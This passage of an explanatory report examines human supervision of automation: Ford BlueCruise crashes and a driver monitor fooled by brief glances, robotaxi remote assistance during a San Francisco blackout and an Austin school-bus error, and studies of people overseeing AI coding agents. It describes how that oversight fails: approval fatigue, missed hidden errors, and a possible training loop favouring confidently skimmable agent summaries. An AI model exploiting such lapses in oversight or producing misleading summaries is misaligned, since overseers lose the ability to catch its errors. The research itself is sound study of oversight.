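The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, and the NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal standard of 0.08. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, which may have impaired her further. She was driving 27 mph over the limit. At 45 mph she would have had almost eight seconds to see the Hyundai instead of five. Another car swerved out of the lane shortly before the crash and may have blocked her view for part of that time.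 Because this crash had so many causes, it is weaker evidence than the San Antonio crash of how hands-free driving affects a sober person.

### What a driver monitor measures

A driver monitoring system checks whether the driver is paying attention and warns them if not. Older systems measured force on the steering wheel. Before a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla's Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. Cameras, such as the one Ford puts on top of the steering column, are an improvement because they can follow the driver's head and eyes.

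BlueCruise alerted drivers after they had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, but a glance back as short as 0.2 seconds usually reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this for an hour without an alert, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere. The San Antonio driver looked away for four of his last five seconds, and the system classified him as attentive throughout.

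In the Philadelphia crash, the camera classified the driver's gaze as directed at the windscreen throughout the five seconds before impact. A picture taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object that looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators seated another person in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded that he was looking at the windscreen. It measured the direction of his gaze, so it could not distinguish the phone from the windscreen behind it.

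Both drivers had therefore passed the system's test for looking, the second step of a takeover, without reaching the third step, understanding. The monitor was also not designed to detect drunkenness or drowsiness. Ford's separate drowsiness feature analysed the driver's steering, so it could not operate while BlueCruise was steering.

Europe has stricter rules. The safety-rating programme Euro NCAP expects an alert after three seconds of looking away, or after a total of ten seconds within any 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. It also expects the system to detect a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026.

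The European rule on repeated glances would stop drivers from resetting the count by looking up for a fifth of a second. It is less clear whether the rule would have prevented the San Antonio crash. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of roughly the last 30 seconds, well over the rule's limit of ten. But Ford's system had already alerted him twice in that time, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and he went back to the screen. If he looked at the road for two seconds after the second alert, the European count would have restarted too. Another alert might have helped, or he might have gone back to the screen again.

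Better monitoring also leaves the driver with a dull job. The NTSB wants manufacturers to design the driving itself to keep drivers engaged, and Fuchs's steering research is one example of how they could. BlueCruise allowed drivers to make small steering corrections without switching it off, but the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver was apparently resting her forearms on it.

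### The recommendations and Ford's answer

The NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. It recommended that Ford's driver monitors in new vehicles count repeated short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and give alerts sooner. It also wanted emergency braking to stay on whenever BlueCruise is active. Drivers could switch it off, although neither driver in these crashes had. The NTSB also wanted Ford to restrict speeding, since even the speed-limiting version of its cruise control could be set to 20 mph above the limit.

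Other recommendations went to the government. The NTSB asked the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, to require effective driver monitoring in all new cars with level 2 systems, along with better recording of crash data. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines covering the whole design, including maximum speeds. It also repeated an earlier call for technology that detects drunk drivers and limits what the car will do. The NTSB can only make recommendations, but it asked for replies within 90 days in its April 2026 letters (NTSB, 2026).

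Ford answered that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to ArcaMax. It called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents" and promised to consider the recommendations seriously. Alcohol did play a part in Philadelphia. In San Antonio, the driver who had been drinking was in the stationary Honda. His drinking may be why he had stopped there, but it does not explain why the Ford driver, who showed no signs of intoxication, ran into him.

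Showing that a system had no defects also only partly defends its design. In both BlueCruise crashes, as on Asiana flight 214, the automation largely worked as its designers intended, but the design relied on a person to catch a problem they were unlikely to notice. CBT News reports that the NTSB thought both crashes would have happened even with an updated version of BlueCruise.

Advertising may have made matters worse. Fortune (2026) describes a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed while talking to her children in the back. The owner's manual requires drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times.

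Automatic emergency braking doesn't depend on the driver noticing anything, and it will probably improve sooner than drivers' attention. From September 2029, a US standard will require most new cars to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and to begin emergency braking at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it braked at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. In the crash data it cites, that drop in speed reduces the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

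Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers had covered one billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise by autumn 2026. That mileage cannot show how safe the system is without a reliable count of crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared similar Nissan and BMW cars with and without level 2 systems and found no reduction in crashes from adding them.

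Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that Ford's next version will handle more of the journey, driving from one highway ramp to another, including merges and interchanges, under the driver's supervision. Research cited by the NTSB found that drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving when they used a newer system from the same manufacturer that could steer for longer without interruption.

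## One person assisting many driverless vehicles

A robotaxi has no driver on board to take over, so the company has to provide help remotely. When the car's software cannot confidently interpret a situation, it sends a request to a remote assistant, an employee who looks at pictures from the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a path. The software still steers and brakes. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human drivers.

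In February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Each request goes to a free assistant with the right certification, and no assistant watches a particular car. The tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way round an obstacle. An exchange typically lasts seconds, and the assistant's next request may come from any car. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, the car keeps driving itself in the meantime, resolves the vast majority of its requests before anybody answers, and can reject the advice.

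Assistants see a car only when it needs help, so they don't have to keep the long, uneventful watch that the operators Bainbridge described did. But they also miss what they would have learned by watching, and have only seconds to make sense of an unfamiliar street.

Assistants also help after a collision. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

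### Fan-out

The number of machines one person can supervise is called fan-out. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, estimated it by dividing the time a robot keeps working after a command by the time a person spends on each robot. A closely related formula uses neglect time (NT), how long a machine can run unattended before its performance drops too far, and interaction time (IT), how long a person needs to put it right:

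fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, its operator can spend those nine minutes attending to nine other drones for a minute each, for a total of ten drones.

The formula assumes that the drones need attention one after another and that the operator notices each of them immediately. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the time a machine spends waiting (WT):

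fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone waits two minutes on average before the operator gets to it, fan-out falls from ten to 9/3 + 1, or four.

They tested this with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated drones on an attack mission. Sometimes a drone waited because the operator was busy with another one, but most of the waiting time arose because the operator had not realised that a drone needed anything. These unnoticed needs made up 63% of all waiting time when few plans had to change and 72% when many did. Under the heavier workload, including the waits cut the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision aid. The cut was smallest with the most automated aid, which armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each aid, so the exact percentages are unreliable,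 but unnoticed needs were the main cause of delay under both workloads.

One aid backfired. It highlighted upcoming busy periods in the schedule and recommended changes, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones.

A car that requests help removes the largest of these delays, since nobody has to notice that it needs help. But the car must then detect when it can't manage alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can actually manage alone from how long a person thinks it can, and finds that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people can handle. With remote assistance, the car's software, rather than a person, estimates how long the car can manage alone. If it requests help too often, it wastes the assistants' time. If it misclassifies a closed lane as open, it may not request help at all, however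 many assistants are on duty.

### A queue with assumed numbers

Waymo does not publish how often its cars need an answer, so the rates in this example are assumptions. Suppose each of the 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. Each car then runs alone for 59.5 minutes and needs half a minute of attention, which gives a fan-out of 120. The requests would keep 25 assistants busy full time, so 70 assistants would spend about 36% of their time on them.

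That staffing would seem generous if the cars' problems were unrelated, because the number of requests in progress would mostly stay between 15 and 35 and almost never reach 70. A manager who looked only at ordinary days might conclude that the company needed only half the staff.

Suppose a power cut knocks out the traffic lights around 829 of the cars, and each of those cars then sends ten requests an hour while the others keep sending requests at their usual rate.

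| Situation | Requests per hour | Assistants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 3,000 | 25 |
| Power cut, ten requests an hour from each affected car | 10,461 | 87 |
| The same, but each request takes a minute | 10,461 | 174 |
| Power cut, two requests an hour from each affected car | 3,829 | 32 |

Seventy assistants can answer 8,400 half-minute requests an hour, so at first the queue grows by about 34 requests a minute. It eventually levels off because waiting cars do not send new requests. If each affected car sends a new request six minutes after its last answer, the queue levels off at about 200 cars, which wait about a minute and a half each. But if the assistants need a minute for each request, perhaps because a dark junction is hard to judge on a screen, the average wait rises to about 13 minutes. Cars in other cities would wait just as long if they shared the same assistants.

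Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied how to staff a remote support centre when requests arrive in batches. In their system, a car in difficulty sends several assistants many simulations of what might happen next, all at once. They concluded that remote support would need far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. Each of their batches comes from a single car, whereas a power cut makes hundreds of cars request help together, and the size of that batch depends on how many cars are in the area.

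### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described how its service ran that day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Some lights were out by noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers took longer. Some cars remained stopped at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

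Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. The commission defines a stoppage as two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, and these vehicles had 1,593 of them. In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car ended up driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo pointed out that not all the stops were at dark traffic lights, and that heavy traffic and other drivers' erratic behaviour also caused some. The total may therefore overstate the effect of slow answers.

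The 96% figure describes how the stops ended, not how long they lasted. A car that blocked a junction for 40 minutes before driving away counts as a success, just like one that stopped for two minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, gives a harsher account of the day. It says at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. It counts at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which does not fit the filing. SFCTA probably confused stops with vehicles.

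The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The blackout had increased requests for help from the cars and, at the same time, from the people trying to move them. Sam Cooper of Waymo admitted at the hearing that the company "did not perform well in that regard".

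Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights, so that it can respond sooner. It can also mark a whole area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their need for assistance. It has promised an open line to the city during large events, trained its hotline staff further and introduced a system for prioritizing urgent problems.

Marking the area is the most promising change, because one decision replaces hundreds of answers to much the same question. In the example above, reducing the affected cars' requests from ten an hour to two would lower the number of assistants needed from 87 to 32. But a mistake in the marking would also affect every car in the area. Hiring more assistants is less efficient, since most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day, but it would also help in an emergency that nobody had thought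 to program for.

Better cars could make such surges harder to handle. Waymo says its cars need less help per mile than they used to and that it will adjust its staffing accordingly. If the ordinary request rate halved and the company halved its staff to 35, the assistants would be as busy as before on a normal day, but the same power cut would still require 78 of them. This resembles Bainbridge's final irony, except that the company loses spare capacity rather than skill.

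Companies handle delays in assistance differently. Interiano writes that an Aurora truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no assistant responds. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors its assistants' workload and makes fewer cars available when it is high. This works better for a gradual increase in demand than a sudden one, because the cars already on the road still need help.

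### Who has the final say

Waymo gives the car final control, though Xu and his colleagues would prefer that a person have it. The usual reason is delay. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 35 mph, a car would travel 13 feet before a remote driver abroad saw the image, and another 13 feet before it received the driver's command. Software on board can react to a cyclist without that delay, so it makes sense for the car to reject a path that has become unsafe.

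A mistake in Austin, Texas, exposed a limit of this protection. On 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

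*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, takes the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified, but more so for answers to a car's questions than for suggested paths. A car can check a suggested path against its surroundings, but it has much less to check an answer against when it asked because it was unsure. In Waymo's own example of a car overriding its assistant, the car delayed taking a suggested path because its sensors could detect a cyclist about to cross it. In Austin, the road past the bus was clear, and the car relied on the assistant for the fact that would have kept it stopped, so the assistant's answer determined what the car did even though the car formally had the final say.

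Markey's office also asks whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. The assistant was in Michigan, so the case is poor evidence against using staff abroad. An ordinary transmission delay is unlikely to be the cause, because the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, but the other drivers passing the bus may have misled the assistant, or the picture may have been unclear.

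Designers could guard more heavily against a wrong "no", because it could have killed a child, while a wrong "yes" would have held up an empty car for a minute. The car could wait until the stop arms folded in, whatever the assistant said, or move only if a second assistant agreed. Daw and colleagues note that giving the same task to several people can improve accuracy. If each assistant wrongly answered "no" once in 100 times, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in 10,000. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two people looking at the same poor picture are likely to make the same mistake. Double-checking also takes twice the staff time, which would be hard to find during a blackout.

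The Austin incident was one of a series. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passings of school buses by Waymo cars before the company recalled its software in December 2025. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB is also investigating an incident on 25 March 2026. A software update can make a car stop for a bus, as the car in Austin did, but the company also has to decide what the car should do when a remote assistant gives a wrong answer.

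### Seven companies, seven practices

Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask how they use remote assistants. Their answers, and what they later told his staff, show how much practice varies:

| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 |
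| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest a path | Nevada | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, or drive the car at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms, or 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | United States | At worst 333 ms |

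Specially trained Waymo staff can also use a tool to prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, they had used it only in training.

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and criticises the companies for setting their own limits. The delay matters most when someone drives the car directly. At Tesla's maximum of 10 mph, a car moves about 4 feet in 300 milliseconds, so the speed limit removes much of the risk. When a stationary car is waiting for a yes or no, the delay is trivial compared with the time the assistant takes to understand the scene. Waymo's average time to an answer is "a matter of seconds", but the blackout showed that the average is a poor guide to waits during a major disruption.

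About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where they must have a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places they serve and leaves the most complex emergencies to staff in the United States. Markey's office considers this arrangement an unnecessary risk. A comparison of the two groups' error rates would be the best evidence on the question, but Waymo has not published one.

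All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is not a useful measure of its software because the cars resolve most of them unaided. That is a fair objection to using the number to judge autonomy, but regulators still need to know how many requests require a person, how long each takes and how many come in at the busiest times. Without these figures, they cannot tell whether 70 assistants are enough. When Markey's office published its report, no federal standards governed remote assistance. California has rules on training remote staff and a law on how driverless cars and their operators deal with emergency services.

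### When the cars do not stop

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had driven into the same construction closure on US 101 on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, as it had from May to late July that year after similar incidents.

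The three cars in one closure are another case of a single cause affecting several vehicles. Cars with the same software are likely to misread the same cones in the same way. If the software classified the lane as open, nothing would have prompted a request for assistance. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo reported eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. The recall that followed covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways.

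Waymo recalled the same vehicles a second time that day because they failed to stay stopped when police officers used hand signals to hold them. By the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy. An officer standing in the road can see the danger directly and has legal authority over the traffic, but can exercise that authority over a driverless car only if its software recognises the signal.

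## Supervising AI agents in office and programming work

Waymo trains and certifies the people who respond to its cars' requests for help, but an AI agent's requests usually go to whoever gave it the task. For example, an office worker might ask an agent to compare a month's invoices with the bank records and email every customer who has not paid. She sets the goal and perhaps reads a plan. The agent then opens files, runs calculations and drafts emails faster than she can follow, sometimes stopping to get her permission for a step such as sending the emails. Finally, she has to judge whether the list of late payers is right, and she can check it fully only by redoing much of the work.

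Pilots and control-room operators also supervise machines, but they have long training, written procedures and instruments that show a few known quantities. An office worker supervising an agent may have started using it that morning. She has no checklist for a total that looks odd, and no normal range for a list of late payers, as a pilot has for airspeed. She is supposed to stop the agent if it goes wrong, but she also wants the job finished, which gives her a reason to let it continue.

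Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who used agents at work, most of them every day. The developers supervised in four ways: they set limits beforehand (such as a list of things the agent must never delete), planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent much. Most never deliberately read its running account of its reasoning, and some noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a job that took unusually long.

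The researchers think the developers could skip watching the agents because they had split the work into small pieces. One developer found that correcting an agent midway did not get it back on track, and so had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and nearly all had years of programming experience. Office workers without that experience would probably find supervising agents harder.

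### Approving one step at a time

Many agents ask for permission before any step that could do damage. When the requests come dozens of times a day, people stop paying close attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off.

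The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which is more revealing because a plan leaves the user something to decide, whereas a permission request usually shows a routine command. But some of those users may have preferred another approach, so the rejection rate does not measure how many mistakes they caught.

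In a more direct test of attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and the code was not their own. Developers whose own projects were at risk might do better. Some of the decline may also have occurred because people who approve without reading get through more requests, and so make up a larger share of the testers who reached the later ones. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of the requests with an automatic check. Still, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so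 fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure.

### What people miss in finished work

A person reviewing finished work has more time than one answering a permission request. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the supplied tests fail in two others, and had an error that the tests did not detect in the remaining two. The experimenters had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions. Before handing in the code, participants could read it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

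Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had results. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the error. Success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the overall rate applies more to these particular errors than to reviewing in general.

In one task the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers traced what participants did in each task, and their counts show where the 43 failures occurred:

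| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as asking the agent to check its own code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested any particular way the code might be wrong. Most of these participants were still busy, so an employer could not identify good reviewers by how much they clicked and typed. Participants who fixed an error spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who did not, and spent a larger share of that time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

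Knowledge of programming helped people fix the hidden errors. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of them, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task containing the error came straight after one with failed tests, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect needs a larger test.

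Some people check less on purpose. In interviews before the experiment, 12 regular users of AI described checking less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had been doing well. One called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others noticed only afterwards that they had checked less, including one who found that an article cited by the AI did not exist. A participant in the main experiment said the tasks felt unimportant and not worth much effort.

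Some of the 43 failures may therefore have been a sensible saving of effort, since nothing in the laboratory depended on the code. The confidence ratings are harder to explain this way, because someone who knowingly skipped the checks should have been less sure of the result.

### Does supervising make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper of August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Reliable oversight takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work. People who use AI for long periods get less practice at these, so they become worse at supervising over time. The paper adds that if developers train an agent on its users' approvals, careless approvals count as successes, and the training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries that encourage more of them.

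The authors cite studies that link AI use to weaker critical thinking and loss of skill, early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model, and developers' complaints that approving an agent's steps is stultifying. This evidence makes the argument plausible, but most of it concerns other kinds of work or other outcomes. Brain connectivity while writing an essay does not measure how well the writer could later spot a bad one. The developers' complaints show that supervising agents is boring, not that it causes a lasting loss of ability.

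Applying these findings to people who supervise agents is an inference, and the authors describe the effect on training as a "potential" feedback loop. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, but they might have recovered after a night's sleep. Researchers could test this directly by following people who supervise agents for several months, planting errors in the agents' work and checking whether the supervisors catch as many as colleagues who still do the work themselves.

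Mitchell and her co-authors consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, so its user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. That is a good reason to expect slower learning, but people may still learn. In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the other three. They fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second. They improved mainly by choosing better checks and understanding the results better, not by checking more often. Practice alone may account for some of the gain. In ordinary work, people often don't find out which errors they missed.

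### The case for checking selectively

Checking everything would remove much of the benefit of delegating, and some usage data suggest that people learn to check selectively. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without approving any steps in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for new users. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes.

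Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents but do it differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The company therefore opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action, which would slow the work without necessarily making it safer.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the same data, plays down the increase, saying that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The rate rises from one turn in 20 to about one in 11. Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. Users interrupted to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help in 7%. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The data do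 not show how many errors experienced or less experienced users missed.

Selective checking is efficient if people know what to check. They can often tell in advance how serious an error would be. One developer in the Microsoft interviews let agents "run wild" on prototypes, and another read every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Both choices are reasonable. People have much more trouble telling which piece of plausible work contains an error, and the 36 programmers' high confidence in faulty code suggests that they often can't. The programmers' experience with agents did not help, though an experiment this small could have missed a modest benefit.

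Software is also an easy case for this kind of oversight, as Anthropic acknowledges, because people can run it and compare versions before release. Software work accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in the company's data. People can't test a contract summary by running it, so the evidence from programmers may overstate how well selective checking works for other office tasks.

### Conditions for effective oversight, and Article 14

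An effective overseer needs the power to intervene, an understanding of what the agent is doing, enough attention to notice a problem, and a motive to look for one. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The table compares these four conditions with the article's requirements, as given in the European Commission's official online text.

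| Condition | What it means for the invoice task | What Article 14 says |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The worker can stop the agent before it sends the emails | People must be able to override or reverse the output, and to stop the system in a safe state |
| Understanding | She knows how the agent decided who had not paid | People must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and interpret its output |
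| Attention | She actually reads the list before approving it | People must be able to monitor the system and remain aware that they may rely on it too much |
| Motive | She wants to find mistakes even if they delay her | Nothing |

The article is most specific about power, but its requirement of a safe state can be hard to meet just by stopping the agent. An agent stopped halfway through changing a database may leave some records in the old format and others in the new one. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also include interruptibility and legibility among their ten principles for managing agents, and they list human oversight as a separate principle.

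Article 14 does less to ensure that reviewers pay attention. It requires that people be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but a tired reviewer can know about the bias and still approve the fiftieth request without reading it. Its opening paragraph also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a regulator might object to a design that leads most users to approve requests unread. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how hard it is to set a clear standard for effectiveness. One possible standard is the share of planted errors that typical users catch in realistic work, which would measure how well oversight works rather than whether the system has a button or a warning.

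None of this is in force yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities among the reasons. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 14 will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. These include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

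The same amendment relaxed companies' duty to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. Article 14 will also leave out much everyday work. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that chases unpaid invoices or edits a company's website probably would not.

### Remedies

Reviewing a plan lets the user apply their judgement before the agent acts, when changes are easy to make. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that planning saved them corrections later. But several then treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. In the task with the ignored refunds, a plan that included subtracting refunds would have reassured a reviewer even though the code did not subtract them. Plan review therefore works best if the user also checks the result against the plan, one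 requirement at a time.

People can give each request more attention when there are fewer of them. Cursor, the maker of another coding tool, reports that about 7% of chats now lead to an interruption when an automatic reviewer screens the agent's actions first. Whether this makes the work safer also depends on which actions the reviewer lets through, and the interruption rate doesn't measure that.

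Agents can also decide when to stop and ask the user for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As with Waymo's cars, this helps only when the software detects that it is uncertain.

Another option is to let the agent finish a unit of work and then show all the changes together. The user can then see how the changes relate, which is difficult when approving them one by one. But the batches have to be small. Developers complained that they had to review the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else.

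Flags on irreversible actions are promising because such actions are rare. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, 0.8% appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and every dangerous action is irreversible. A user asked to approve every action will see one dangerous request in 1,000, while a user asked to approve only irreversible actions will see one in eight and is much more likely to expect it.

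An AI model estimated the 0.8% by judging each action in isolation. Some harmful actions also look reversible. An agent's wrong figure in a spreadsheet is easy to correct on Monday, but by Friday a manager may have used it to set a budget. Flags should therefore depend on who will use the result and how soon, as well as on whether the software can undo the step.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and dividing long or high-stakes jobs among several people. The decline among Anthropic's testers gives some support to shorter sessions, but rest would not solve the larger problem, because most testers approved the dangerous command early on. Rotation is also harder when the work depends on context. A colleague can take over a queue of routine payments in minutes, but may need a day to learn what a piece of software is supposed to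 do.

Many people in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment needed help deciding what to check. The paper suggests that agents could point out which requirements the tests had not covered. In the invoice task, the agent might report that it had not tested any customer with a credit note, and the worker could then look one up. This modest change addresses the most common failure in the experiment, but the researchers did not test it. Users may also resist being made to think, since early evidence suggests that they dislike some designs that reduce over-reliance.

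Employers largely determine reviewers' motives. Mitchell and her co-authors want companies to drop targets that reward output alone, and to assign approval to someone who does not benefit from granting it. Having a second person approve every step would cancel the savings from using an agent, but a company could afford this for the few irreversible steps. They also propose tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to evaluate their staff.

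## Loss of skill when the machine does the work

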